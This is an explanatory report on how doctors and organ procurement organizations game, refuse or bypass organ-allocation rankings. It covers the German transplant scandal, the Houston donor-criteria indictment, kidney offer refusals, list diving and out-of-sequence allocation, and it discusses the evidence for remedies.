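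An anonymous caller tipped off Germany's organ donation foundation in 2011, and in July 2012 newspapers reported that a surgeon at the university hospital in Göttingen had falsified dialysis and laboratory data. Auditors then examined transplants from 2010 and 2011 at all 24 German liver programs. They found serious violations at four, including Göttingen and Leipzig.

German MELD scores already looked unusually high when the scandal broke. Quante and colleagues noted at the time that 43% of German patients who received a liver through MELD in 2010 had scores of at least 30, a higher proportion than in most other European countries. They suggested that the causes might be a shortage of donors and the growing number of older donor livers, which are a poor match for the sickest patients. False data may also have raised the proportion, but probably not by much. In an earlier German study that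 they cite, only 53% of recipients with such high scores survived a year, so most must have been very sick.

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter, arguing that moving his own patients up the waiting list had endangered the people they overtook. The regional court acquitted him in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in June 2017. The courts did not find that he had intended anyone's death, and falsifying data to gain priority was not a crime in itself at the time. This was the central prosecution in the German scandal, although OPTN's white paper says the scandal led to "multiple convictions."

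Parliament closed the legal gap in 2013 by making it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to deliberately record or report false data about a patient's health to gain priority for that patient. Auditors visit every program at least once every three years. Doctors from several specialties must jointly approve listing decisions, so a surgeon can no longer make them alone.

The scandal may have reduced the supply by far more organs than the false reports diverted. OPTN puts the fall in donation at 20% to 40%. Nationally, the number of deceased donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, or 27%. At about three organs per donor, that is roughly 1,000 fewer organs a year. But the number of donors had already fallen from 1,296 in 2010, so the scandal may not explain the whole decline.

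### Houston patients who could not receive offers

Federal prosecutors allege that a Houston surgeon used the database to keep his own patients from getting livers. US programs enter limits on the donors they will accept for each patient, such as a range of ages and weights. If a donor falls outside those limits, the computer leaves the patient off the match run. One entry in the Houston case required the donor to be a toddler weighing 300 pounds, according to Law & Crime. A patient with limits like these can have a correct MELD score and an active place on the list but never receive an offer.

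The case became public in April 2024, when Memorial Hermann–Texas Medical Center announced it was suspending its liver program over irregularities in "donor acceptance criteria," as Houston Landing reported. In February 2025 the OPTN declared the hospital a member not in good standing, its most severe sanction. The program reopened a year after the suspension.

A federal grand jury indicted the program's surgical director, John Stevenson Bynon Jr., in January 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters, each carrying up to five years in prison. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* (2026), the patients, their families and other members of the care team did not know about the entries. Medicare paid for care as if the patients could receive organ offers.

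The Independent's *Houston doctor indicted on charges he falsified records* (2026) reports that one of the five patients in the indictment could not receive offers for about 149 days and died in February 2024. Another could not receive offers for about 69 days and died during transplant surgery in December 2023. A third, who needed a liver urgently, died two days after the alleged change. The other two received transplants at different hospitals. The indictment gives no motive, according to Newsday.

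Bynon pleaded not guilty in February 2026, KPRC's *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care* (2026) reports. In May he asked the court to dismiss the case. In his motion, according to ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records* (2026), he acknowledges changing the criteria for five patients but says they were too ill for surgery. He says he kept them active on the list until their health improved, in line with guidance that UNOS issued during the COVID-19 pandemic. He also faces three civil cases. *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reports that the criminal case was still open in August and that he was due back in federal court on August 20.

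If the defense is right, Bynon made a clinical judgment that surgeons are entitled to make. But a program can also act on that judgment by making a patient inactive or refusing each offer, and either step leaves a record that colleagues can see and question. Impossible donor criteria also prevent a transplant, but the patient still appears to be waiting for a liver. Safeguards against inflated scores would not catch this because it does not involve inflating a score.

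### Duty to the patient and fairness to the list

A doctor's first loyalty is to their own patient, and gaming may well help that patient. OPTN accepts in its white paper that unnecessary treatment can be in a patient's interest if the benefit of an earlier transplant outweighs the risk of complications. Doctors may feel more justified if they believe the formula underrates their patient, or that other programs are gaming and their own patients will fall behind.

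Gaming can push a sicker patient down the list. The white paper calls that patient a "statistical victim" because the doctor never meets them and usually nobody can identify them. The patient who receives the treatment also faces its risks, including dangerous heart rhythms from stimulating drugs and pneumonia from long periods on a ventilator. Consent would require telling the patient about these risks and the harm to others. The white paper concludes that gaming is unethical even when it benefits the patient.

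It assigns the task of balancing the two duties to allocation rules that apply equally to everyone, rather than to doctors, because even well-meaning doctors may be unable to weigh strangers' needs fairly against those of a patient they know. This argument is persuasive if the rules are reasonably accurate and other programs follow them.

Snyder's results show why the behavior of other programs matters. In the example of two rival centers, the order of patients stays the same if both game the score. If only the first center stops, its patient with a score of 30 drops behind the second center's patient with 28. By stopping, the first center makes the list less accurate and harms its own patient. This suggests that appeals to conscience will achieve little as long as the rules reward particular treatments, though it does not excuse false records, and the example leaves out patients at programs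 that never gamed. An exception request is the better option for a patient whom the formula underrates, because other clinicians can examine the argument.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to stop ranking patients by things that doctors can easily change. When intensive care stopped counting toward priority, its use fell most where centers had the strongest incentive to game the ranking. Blood tests are harder to manipulate than a hospital admission, but doctors in the German programs still misreported them. A formula based on blood tests may also still have to include a treatment, as MELD does with dialysis, because the test results are misleading if the treatment is ignored.

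Objective thresholds have had mixed results. In 1999 the network made it harder to put heart patients in the top level. Snyder describes a 2004 study by Scanlon and colleagues, which found that areas with more heart centers had a larger share of recipients in that level before the change, but not after it. The improvement may not have lasted, since the editorials on catheters and status 1A were published in the following decades. The 2018 reform required measurements of heart function before a patient with a balloon pump could qualify for status 2, but pump use among recipients still rose about fourfold.

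In response, OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) proposed another threshold. Programs would have to show that heart-stimulating drugs had failed before a device could qualify a patient for status 2, with different criteria for emergencies. To extend status 2, they would have to show that the patient could not come off the device while still on the drugs. The board approved the change in December 2023, and stricter criteria took effect in September 2025. A device still raises a patient's priority, but the rule should make it harder to justify using one in a stable patient. Programs can also respond by requesting exceptions, so a fall in pump use would not by itself show that the rule had worked.

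Audits can find false records, as they did at four German programs. There is much less evidence that they deter falsification, because Germany introduced regular audits, joint approval and a new criminal offense at almost the same time. Auditors also cannot easily tell why a doctor chose a treatment that the patient really received. Joint approval has a more obvious benefit in cases like Houston, where colleagues allegedly did not know about the changes. If a second clinician had been required to confirm any severe restriction on acceptable donors, the changes would have been exposed within days.

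Penalties have the weakest evidence. The Chicago settlements came after the OPTN had removed the reward for intensive care, so they cannot explain the drop in the use of intensive care. Prosecutors also have trouble fitting the harm into existing law. The Göttingen charges depended on what the surgeon intended for patients he had never met, while the Houston charges concern false statements in health care records. Germany's new offense does not require proof that anyone died, but it applies to false data, so it probably would not cover a doctor who starts real but unnecessary dialysis to raise a patient's score.

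## Refusing an organ the ranking has offered

A transplant surgeon can decline any organ on a patient's behalf without approval from a review board, the OPTN or the patient. This is the most common override. Programs decline more than 99% of kidney offers, according to a figure cited in *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates With Lower* (King, Husain and colleagues, 2023). The percentage is so high partly because programs refuse unpopular kidneys many times. *Association Between Declined Offers of Deceased Donor Kidney Allograft and Outcomes* (Husain, King and colleagues, 2019) reports that the typical transplanted kidney is offered to seven candidates before a program accepts it, and that a quarter are offered to at least 73 first.

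### From the offer to the refusal code

An electronic offer can reach a program before its patient is first in line. If nobody responds, the system sends reminders after 10 and 20 minutes, according to UNOS's *Frequently asked questions about DonorNet organ offer system changes* (2018). A program that doesn't want to refuse yet can enter a "provisional yes," which keeps the patient in line without committing the program to accept the organ. If the patients ahead drop out, the OPO calls to say that this patient is now first and to ask for a final decision. If the program misses the deadline, the OPO is allowed but not required to move on to the next patient.

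The program also records a reason for each refusal. Between July 2019 and June 2020, 66% of refusals were coded "donor age or quality," which gives little detail about what was wrong with the organ. OPTN's *Update to Refusal Codes* (2021) replaced the old list with 42 codes, and programs began using them on December 2, 2021, according to *Early Evaluation Of The Impact Of Change In UNet Organ Refusal Code* (2022). The new codes cover problems such as a poor biopsy result, a patient who is traveling, a lapse in insurance and a transplant team that is too busy. No code covers a surgeon's preference to give the organ to another of the program's patients, so the surgeon has to choose a different reason or write one in under "Other."

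Programs can decline a kidney without telling the patient about the offer or the reason for refusing it, and they often do.

### How much programs differ

Programs respond very differently to similar organs. US lung programs accepted 29.9% of 15,847 offers for the patient ranked first. After adjustment for the donor, the patient and geography, acceptance rates ranged from 9% to 67%, and each 10% increase in a program's rate was associated with a 36% lower risk of death on the waiting list. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which programs accepted between 12.3% and 61.5% of hearts offered for first-ranked patients. Each 10% increase was associated with 27% lower waitlist mortality, and five-year results after transplant were no worse.

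Patients at programs that accept more organs spend less time waiting, so fewer of them die before a transplant even if each day on the list is as dangerous as it is elsewhere. *Heart and lung organ offer acceptance practices of transplant programs* (2018) separates the effect of shorter waits from that of lower daily risk. Higher acceptance was associated with a lower chance of ever dying or becoming too sick for a transplant while on the list (hazard ratios of 0.86 for hearts and 0.75 for lungs), but the rate among patients still waiting was almost unchanged (0.98 and 0.99). SRTR (2018), the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyzes national data, concludes that these programs probably offer better access to transplants rather than better care during the wait.

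Some of this benefit is taken from patients elsewhere, because an organ that one program accepts is no longer available to the next. But higher acceptance was also associated with more organs transplanted per donor, so the benefit doesn't come entirely from other patients.

British programs also vary, declining from 53% to 88% of hearts from brain-dead donors, according to *Excellence in Organ Utilisation*. *It’s not necessarily science based*, an interview study of British heart and lung teams, reports differences between individual clinicians as well as between hospitals.

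The less attractive a kidney is, the more transplant programs differ in their willingness to accept it. *Quantifying Center-level Aggressiveness in Transplanting Suboptimal, Deceased Donor Kidneys* compares 193 US programs, which typically accepted kidneys from about 7% of the suboptimal donors they were offered. When a kidney had spent more than 36 hours in cold storage, the odds of acceptance at the more willing of two randomly chosen programs were typically 4.9 times the odds at the other.

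### The 16-fold gap in kidney transplants

*Major Variation across Local Transplant Centers in Probability of Kidney Transplant* (King, Husain and colleagues, 2020) reports that among 34,728 adults who joined the waiting list in 2015, the probability of getting a deceased donor's kidney within three years ranged from 4.0% at one program to 64.2% at another. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that the speed of kidney transplantation varies about 16-fold between centers, according to ABC News' *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine shows the US organ transplant* (2026). That figure comes from the 2020 study, which measured the chance of a transplant rather than its speed.

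Refusals explain only part of this gap. Among programs that drew on the same local supply of organs, transplant probability typically differed 2.3-fold, and in places tenfold. A program's transplant probability correlated with its willingness to accept hard-to-place kidneys (r = 0.55) and with the local organ supply (r = 0.44). The first correlation corresponds to about 30% of the variation between programs. The data predate March 2021, when the OPTN changed the geographic rules for kidneys, so the gap may be wider or narrower today.

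### Patients who died after their programs said no

Husain's 2019 study followed 280,041 adults who received at least one kidney offer between 2008 and 2015. It counted only kidneys that surgeons eventually transplanted, so every refused kidney was later accepted for someone lower on the list. During the study, 25,967 of these patients died waiting, and another 59,359 left the list for reasons other than death or a transplant. The patients who died had received a median of 16 offers, compared with 17 for patients who got a deceased donor's kidney. Programs cited the quality of the organ or donor in 92.6% of refusals and the patient's circumstances in 2.6%.

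These deaths can't all be blamed on refusals. If a program had accepted a kidney for a patient who later died, the person who received it would have kept waiting. Surgeons also didn't know which patients would die, but they could have foreseen some of the risk. Of the patients who died, 59% had diabetes, compared with 36% of those who received a deceased donor's kidney. Refusing a mediocre kidney makes sense only if the patient is likely to live long enough to get a better one. Husain and colleagues argue that even a marginal kidney gives most patients a better chance of survival than staying on dialysis.

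They acknowledge that accepting more offers would not by itself increase the number of kidneys. Any gain for the whole waiting list would have to come from wasting fewer kidneys and reducing damage in storage. About one in five recovered kidneys went unused at the time, and a run of refusals is one reason an OPO may stop following the ranking.

### Turning down four patients to reach a fifth

A program with several patients near the top of a match run can refuse a kidney for the first few and accept it for the next. King and colleagues call this "list diving." They studied 11 programs with no local competitor, which could pass over their own patients without losing the kidney to another hospital. Of 4,668 kidneys transplanted there from 2015 to 2019, 68% went to someone other than the program's top-ranked patient, typically the one ranked fourth. Across all 231 US programs that used local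 kidneys in 2019, the share was 76%.

Many of these refusals were presumably routine, made because the first patient had a fever or antibodies against the donor. In *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026) tried to isolate the deliberate ones by looking at when programs responded. They counted a transplant as targeted if the program entered its responses for at least four higher-ranked patients simultaneously, either with or after its response for the patient who got the kidney. They excluded children, multi-organ transplants and kidneys that OPOs had placed outside the usual sequence. Of 27,793 transplants from 2015 to 2018, 1,968 (7.1%) met this definition.

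| | Targeted transplants | Other transplants |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of recipient | 58.7 | 53.1 |
| Average donor risk index (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Average wait before transplant | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Patient and kidney both surviving at one year | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The difference in survival was not statistically significant after adjustment, and neither were the differences at three and five years.

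This looks like sensible matching. An older patient is at greater risk from another year of dialysis and has less need of a kidney that will last for decades, so a lower-quality kidney now may be the right choice, while a younger patient may do better to wait. Skipped patients who later received a transplant tended to get better kidneys, with an average risk index of 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the kidneys their programs had declined.

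But they also waited longer, 3.2 years compared with 2.5 for recipients whose programs had never skipped them in this way, and they did not survive longer or have better kidney function a year after transplant. Gupta and colleagues estimate that 99.5% of them had missed at least one kidney that offered the same or a better chance of surviving the first year, on average 8.4 months before their transplant. This percentage is less alarming than it sounds, because more than nine in ten recipients survive the first year with a working kidney, and the advantage of a better kidney may take much longer to show. Among several earlier offers, at least one is likely to look as good on this measure.

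The chosen patients showed no survival gain over other recipients, but this doesn't show that the programs chose badly, because the choice was between a transplant now and more time on dialysis. A comparison among recipients leaves out patients who died waiting. The timestamps are also ambiguous, since a coordinator may enter several separately considered decisions at once. The number of targeted transplants fell to 1,263 when the researchers excluded refusals made because the patient was ill, unavailable or unwilling, or for a reason the program had written in.

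The argument for calling it a private re-ranking is that the program, rather than national policy, chooses the principle. National policy ranks kidney patients largely by waiting time. A program that skips the longest-waiting patient for one who will benefit more from this kidney applies a different principle. That principle may be better, but the skipped patient never agreed to it and usually doesn't know about it. Programs also don't seem to apply one principle consistently. King's study of list diving found that some kidneys went to patients with longer expected survival than those skipped, and others to patients with shorter expected survival. Even among the best fifth of kidneys, only 44% went to the top-ranked patient. If programs wrote down their matching criteria in advance, an auditor could at least check whether they followed them.

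### Why surgeons have the last word, and what distorts it

Clinicians are free to refuse an organ because no score fully measures how good it is for a particular patient. A surgeon may see a doubtful biopsy or an extra artery, or know that the patient has an infection today. Husain told the Associated Press that some surgeons have more experience with complex kidneys, so a team without that experience may be right to refuse one that another hospital could use safely. Some of the variation in refusals between programs is therefore justified, but that doesn't help a patient who doesn't know the other hospital exists.

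Surgeons can also be too cautious. *Implementing the Lung Donor (LUNDON) acceptability score in U.S. donor management*, a plan for testing a score of donor lung quality, cites evidence that more than 40% of the lungs that programs decline may be suitable for transplant. Husain and colleagues cite a study in which the number of earlier refusals was unrelated to how well a kidney did after transplant. That study could include only kidneys that someone eventually accepted, so it doesn't show that the earlier refusals were mistakes.

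The surgeon and the program are held responsible for a transplant that fails, and for years the OPTN's performance reviews covered only what happened after surgery. A death a month after receiving a risky kidney counted against the program, but a death on the waiting list after 16 refusals did not. A program that does 50 kidney transplants a year with 95% one-year survival has two or three failures in a typical year, so two more would nearly double the total. Risk adjustment should protect programs that take difficult cases, but it can account only for risks recorded in the data. Husain says fear of a lower score has long contributed to reluctance to use less-than-perfect organs.

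### Filters, acceptance ratings and payments

An offer filter lets a transplant program specify in advance which kinds of organ it does not want, and the system then skips the program's patients when such an organ becomes available. This saves time if the program would have refused anyway. It also hides the refusal, because blocked offers never reach a surgeon.

Since July 2023 the OPTN has monitored offer acceptance as well as survival, according to The Alliance. The measure compares the number of organs a program accepted with the number expected for similar offers to similar patients. Biscotti, Holzhauser and colleagues, in *Advancements in Action*, report a ratio of 0.73 for their own heart program in 2024–2025, or about 27% fewer acceptances than expected. The OPTN's *Offer Acceptance Collaborative Improvement Guide* (2023) advises programs to review past offers and update each patient's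 donor criteria.

A program can raise its acceptance ratio without accepting more organs by filtering out offers it would have declined. Suppose it accepts 8 kidneys against an expected 10, for a ratio of 0.8. If it filters out a group of offers that accounted for 2 of the expected acceptances and none of the actual ones, the ratio rises to 1.0. Husain and colleagues objected in 2019 that the registry's measure left out offers a program had screened out in advance. The Alliance's advice to programs also mentions reducing the number of declines that count against them. Regulators would need to look at filters and acceptance ratios together to tell real improvement from the effect of filtering.

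Medicare is now testing whether financial incentives change how transplant programs behave. Its Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) model runs from July 2025 to June 2031 and is mandatory for eligible kidney programs in half of the country's donation areas. According to *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, programs earn points for the number of transplants, their offer acceptance ratio and how many transplanted kidneys keep working. High scorers receive up to $15,000 per Medicare transplant and, starting with the year that began in July 2026, low scorers owe up to $2,000. Programs in the other half of the country serve as a comparison group, so the test should give better evidence than the before-and-after studies common in this field.

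### Telling patients about declined offers

Husain and colleagues proposed that programs routinely tell patients and their kidney doctors about declined offers after the fact, including the reasons. In December 2025 CMS proposed something similar for programs in the IOTA model. Unless they opted out, Medicare patients would have received a notice twice a year saying how many organs their program had declined for them and why, according to PolicyRisk's *Medicare Tweaks Payment Rules to Boost Organ Transplants*.

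The American Hospital Association argued in *AHA Comments on CMS’ Proposed Rule on the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* that the proposed transparency rules would add paperwork and confuse patients. ACDIS's *CMS issues final rule making changes to the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* reports that CMS dropped the notices from the final rule in June 2026, partly in response to such concerns. However, the summary in CMS's *Medicare Program; Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) still lists them among the things the agency may monitor.

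The hospitals' concern about confusion is reasonable. A count of refusals alone would alarm many patients, since almost all offers are refused, some of them when the patient is too ill for surgery. A notice listing only the kidneys that the program refused for the patient and then gave to someone lower on its list would be shorter and much more useful.

The final rule requires programs in the model to review with each Medicare patient, at least every six months, which kinds of kidney the patient would accept. They can do this by mail or email. The review covers the patient's preferences but not the program's filters, so a patient willing to take an older kidney may still not learn that the program screens out older kidneys.

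Patients can also compare programs on SRTR's public website. Its *Kidney Transplant Predicted Waiting Times* warns that some programs are more likely than others to accept offers. Katherine Screws, a Phoenix woman whose intestine was destroyed in a car crash, learned this from an OPO that showed her data on which organs hospitals refuse. She joined the list at a hospital across the country and had a transplant within weeks, three years after the crash. Many patients can't travel that far, but Allyson Hart, who helped design the website's tools, says in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026) that asking a program why others are faster sometimes gets it to accept more offers.

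## Skipping patients on the list to save an organ from waste

When OPO staff fear that repeated refusals will leave a kidney unusable, they sometimes stop following the match run and offer the kidney to a program they expect to accept it. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that allocation out of sequence rose from about 1 in 45 transplanted organs in 2018 to nearly 1 in 5 by 2024.

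### What a slow search costs

A few more hours in storage harm a kidney, but the harm is fairly small. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* (Punjala, Logan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 160,325 US transplants from December 2007 onward. After adjustment for donor and recipient, kidneys kept in cold storage for 32 to 36 hours had a 10% higher risk of failing than those kept for 16 to 20 hours. Each extra hour raised the risk by 0.4% to 0.5% for medium-quality kidneys, but had no significant effect for the best and the worst kidneys.

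The greater danger is that nobody transplants the kidney. Each refusal lengthens storage, and programs cite long storage as a reason for refusing, which makes another refusal more likely. Even if each program takes only 30 minutes to make a final decision, ten programs deciding in turn take five hours. Notifying several programs in advance saves some time, but a program that provisionally accepts can still refuse.

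### The wastage clause

The Final Rule lets a transplant program give an organ to a medically suitable patient outside the usual order if the organ would otherwise go to waste. For example, a kidney may already be at the hospital when the intended recipient develops a fever. The program can then use it for someone else, but it must justify the decision to the OPTN and the OPO.

OPOs had some reason to think the clause covered them too. When CMS drew up new performance rules for OPOs, commenters objected that an OPO following the list sometimes runs out of time to place an organ. CMS pointed to the clause in reply and said the constraints of the allocation system did not excuse a failure to place a transplantable organ. The OPTN quoted this reply in March 2025 when defending its members' conduct to HRSA. A month earlier, HRSA (2025) had insisted that only transplant programs may invoke the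 clause, and only for a particular organ at risk, not to avoid waste in general.

The two positions are technically compatible, because CMS also mentioned only transplant programs. But CMS was answering a complaint about what OPOs should do when time is short, so an OPO could reasonably have concluded that it should find a willing program and let that program rely on the clause. CMS and HRSA are both part of HHS, so a single department was giving OPOs confusing guidance.

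### How an open offer works

Suppose ten programs have refused a kidney on behalf of the first 28 patients on the match run. National policy does not say when the OPO may stop offering the kidney in list order, so its staff decide. They call a program that often takes difficult kidneys and offer it this one without naming a patient. The program can choose anyone on its own list, and it picks a patient at position 460 on the match run. The OPO then enters a bypass code for the patients it skipped, usually the code for an "expedited placement attempt."

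An open offer passes over patients at other hospitals, unlike a surgeon's choice among one program's own patients. HRSA argues that open offers break the law, which requires OPOs to offer organs to individual patients, not to programs.

Open offers are also hard to audit. HRSA found that some OPO staff make them by personal cell phone and text message, outside the matching system. OPOs have 30 days to complete the record of a match run, so the OPTN cannot rely on the record's timestamps to show when staff stopped following the list.

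If all the skipped patients' programs would have refused the kidney, the open offer gives someone a transplant and the skipped patients lose nothing. But if the program treating the patient at position 35 would have accepted, that patient has lost a kidney that was in no danger of going to waste. Nobody asks that program, so the record does not show whether it would have accepted.

### Why the counts differ

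Researchers count skipped patients from the codes that OPOs enter. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, used three codes and found that 4,385 of the 37,215 transplanted kidneys in their 2022–2023 sample (11.8%) had gone out of sequence. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, used the same codes but also searched OPOs' notes under "Other, specify" for terms such as "expedited" and "open offer." Their yearly counts total 5,578 for the same two years. The gap is partly because Guan and colleagues excluded some donors, including those whose organs followed nonstandard pathways.

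The code "Other, specify" can also lead to overcounting. If an OPO has to rerun the match, for example, it may use the code for patients whose programs refused the organ the first time. Undercounting is harder to fix. In what Yu and colleagues call a ranked open offer, programs enter ordinary refusals for everyone above the eventual recipient, so the data don't distinguish the transplant from one that followed the list.

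These differences affect how fast out-of-sequence transplants appear to have grown. *Health Equity*, the law firm Hooper Lundy's summary of a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, gives 342 out-of-sequence kidney transplants in 2020 (2% of those from deceased donors) and 2,927 in 2023 (16%). Yu and colleagues count 328 and 3,489 for those years and 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors. Their counts rose by 32% from 2023 to 2024. Comparing their 2024 count with the 2023 count in *Health Equity* would instead give a rise of 57%.

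### Why OPOs began skipping more patients

Two national changes came shortly before the increase. In March 2021 the OPTN began sharing kidneys within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital instead of giving priority to the OPO's own territory. According to OPTN's *Eliminate Use of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation*, the share of transplants outside that territory then rose from 30% to 60%. The median distance between the donor and transplant hospitals increased from 71 to 120 nautical miles, and the median time in cold storage from 17.2 to 19.5 hours. OPOs had to deal with more programs, many of them unfamiliar, before placing a kidney.

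Around the same time, CMS began judging OPOs partly by how many organs reached a transplant, and it can decertify those that do badly. OPOs therefore have a strong reason to place a kidney with anyone who will take it. The OPTN says CMS also encourages OPOs to pursue older and more complicated donors, whose organs are harder to place. Jesse Schold, one of Yu's coauthors, told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that the rise in skipping was associated with this new scrutiny.

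Gupta and colleagues note that the two changes happened almost together, so their effects are hard to separate. Neither change explains why OPOs behave so differently under the same national rules. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* reports that in 2022 and 2023, individual OPOs placed anywhere from none to 43% of their kidneys out of sequence. Five OPOs accounted for 29% of the national total. Some OPOs probably had more difficult donors, but local habits and relationships likely matter too.

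An informal tie between an OPO and a program can be innocent. Staff under time pressure will call the surgeon who said yes last month, and that may well be the fastest way to place the kidney. But the same pattern could result from favoritism. According to HRSA, members of the OPTN's compliance committee discussed an OPO in November 2024 whose chief executive had business ties with a local transplant center. They were concerned that the number of out-of-sequence organs going there pointed to possible "organ diversion." Their suspicion involved only one OPO, and no one can confirm it or rule it out from codes that list only "expedited placement."

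### Two kidneys from the same donor

OPOs usually justify skipping patients by pointing to the quality of the organ. Yu and colleagues tested this by looking at donors who had one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence. Among all US kidneys transplanted from 2020 to 2024, they found 8,544 donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence, and 4,313 of these donors had such a split pair. Both kidneys in a pair come from the same donor, so the donor's age, medical history and cause of death are the same. The kidneys can still differ if one has a damaged artery, for instance, and the national data do not record this.

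| Year | All kidneys transplanted out of sequence | From split pairs | Split pairs: median position at which skipping began | Split pairs: median number of programs that had received offers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 97 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 323 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 881 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 1,315 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 1,698 | 28 | 10 |

The number of programs OPOs tried before leaving the list fell from 14 to 10 (last column), a much smaller drop than the one from position 393 to position 28. Positions count patients, and one program may have dozens of patients near the top of a match run. The 2020 figure is also based on only 97 kidneys from 15 OPOs, whereas by 2024 all 56 OPOs were splitting pairs in this way.

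Ten programs is still a short search for a kidney when the donor's other kidney has already been accepted. The first kidney of each pair typically went to the patient at position 9, and researchers often treat a kidney as hard to place only after about 100 refusals. When an OPO began skipping patients before that point, the earlier refusals were more likely to be for reasons related to the patient, such as a positive test for antibodies against the donor, and less likely to be for reasons related to the kidney. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the kidney itself was the problem.

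Yu and colleagues also argue that an OPO in a hurry should offer the second kidney to the program that has just accepted the first, but only 14% of second kidneys went to that program. Second kidneys traveled a median of 171 nautical miles when they went to a different program and 99 when they went to the same one. The researchers acknowledge that a program may have a good reason to take only one imperfect kidney, because taking both would double its risk.

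Anatomy may explain some of the remaining cases. Of the kidneys placed out of sequence, 58% were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to implant because the vein is shorter. If the side made no difference, close to 50% would be right kidneys, so the imbalance is too small to account for most of the split pairs.

| Split pairs, 2020–2024 | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
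|---|---|---|
| Median position of recipient | 9 | 462 |
| Median age of recipient | 57 | 60 |
| Male | 57% | 66% |
| Black | 40% | 32% |
| White | 51% | 55% |
| Asian | 7% | 11% |
| Private insurance | 23% | 29% |
| College degree, including two-year degrees | 26% | 30% |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Median time on dialysis, for the others | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Median distance from the OPO | 122 nautical miles | 164 nautical miles |
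| Median time in cold storage | 19.4 hours | 24.1 hours |

Some of these differences arise because kidney patients rank largely by waiting time, so a patient at position 462 will usually have spent less time on dialysis than a patient at position 9. The differences in race and insurance may partly reflect who gets onto the list before starting dialysis. They still matter, because ranking by time on dialysis protects patients whose doctors referred them late, and an open offer removes that protection.

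Recipients of the two kidneys did about equally well. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the death rate was 16% lower among those who received a kidney out of sequence, with a confidence interval from 30% lower to 2% higher. Kidney failure was 13% less common in the same group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Programs were free to choose the recipient, but there is no clear sign that they used this freedom to make kidneys last longer. The extra hours in storage also did no visible harm. The study did not track outcomes for the patients whom OPOs skipped.

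One hospital's results were somewhat more favorable. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 498 transplants at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of them out of sequence. Those 89 recipients were older than the others and had waited about 13 months less on average, but there was no significant difference in race or sex. Survival after four years was similar. The hospital says it tried to match these kidneys to patients who could benefit from a quick transplant and had a low risk of rejection. The kidneys were of ordinary quality, averaging 51 on the kidney donor index (KDPI, from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst), compared with 49 for the others.

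### Lungs that go to healthier patients

Skipping is less common for lungs but may do more harm, because a lung patient near the top of the list may not survive until the next offer, whereas a kidney patient can usually stay on dialysis. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, July 2025) reported that 558 of 7,914 US lung transplants (7.1%) from September 2021 to June 2024 were out of sequence. The share rose from 4% before the switch to the composite allocation score to 10% afterward.

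The argument that skipping patients saves organs from waste is stronger for lungs than for the split pairs of kidneys. Lungs placed out of sequence came from farther away (a median of 370 nautical miles, compared with 239), spent longer without a blood supply (7.6 hours, compared with 6.3), and more often came from donors whose hearts had stopped. Surgeons use only about 17% of available donor lungs, so many of those placed out of sequence might otherwise have gone unused.

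Patients who received lungs out of order were less sick than those who received them in order. Fewer were in the hospital, on a ventilator or on ECMO before the operation. They left the hospital about four days sooner (after adjustment), had less early rejection, and died within 30 days at about the same rate. Healthier patients tend to recover faster from surgery, and adjustment may not remove all of that advantage, so these results do not show that the lungs went to the right people. The lung score gives priority to people in danger of dying soon, and skipping moved lungs away from them.

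Three of the 66 lung programs performed 27% of the out-of-sequence transplants. These programs were large and used more lungs from less-than-ideal donors. This fits with OPOs calling the programs most likely to accept, but it also means a patient's chance of benefiting from an out-of-sequence offer depends heavily on the hospital.

### Were the kidneys really at risk?

AOPO, the trade association for OPOs, calls the practice "rescue pathway allocation" and describes it as a carefully considered way to prevent waste when programs keep refusing an organ. The need for such a route is hard to deny. A third of the out-of-sequence kidneys in 2022 and 2023 had already been refused at least 100 times, and the other two-thirds had fewer refusals, according to *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*. If OPOs had kept going down the list for the first group,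 some of those kidneys would probably have been discarded.

OPOs do not appear to reserve skipping for the kidneys with the worst quality ratings. Punjala and colleagues found that only 7% of kidneys placed out of sequence after March 2021 had a KDPI above 85, compared with 5% of all transplanted kidneys. Another 15% of the out-of-sequence kidneys had a KDPI below 20, which puts them among the best.

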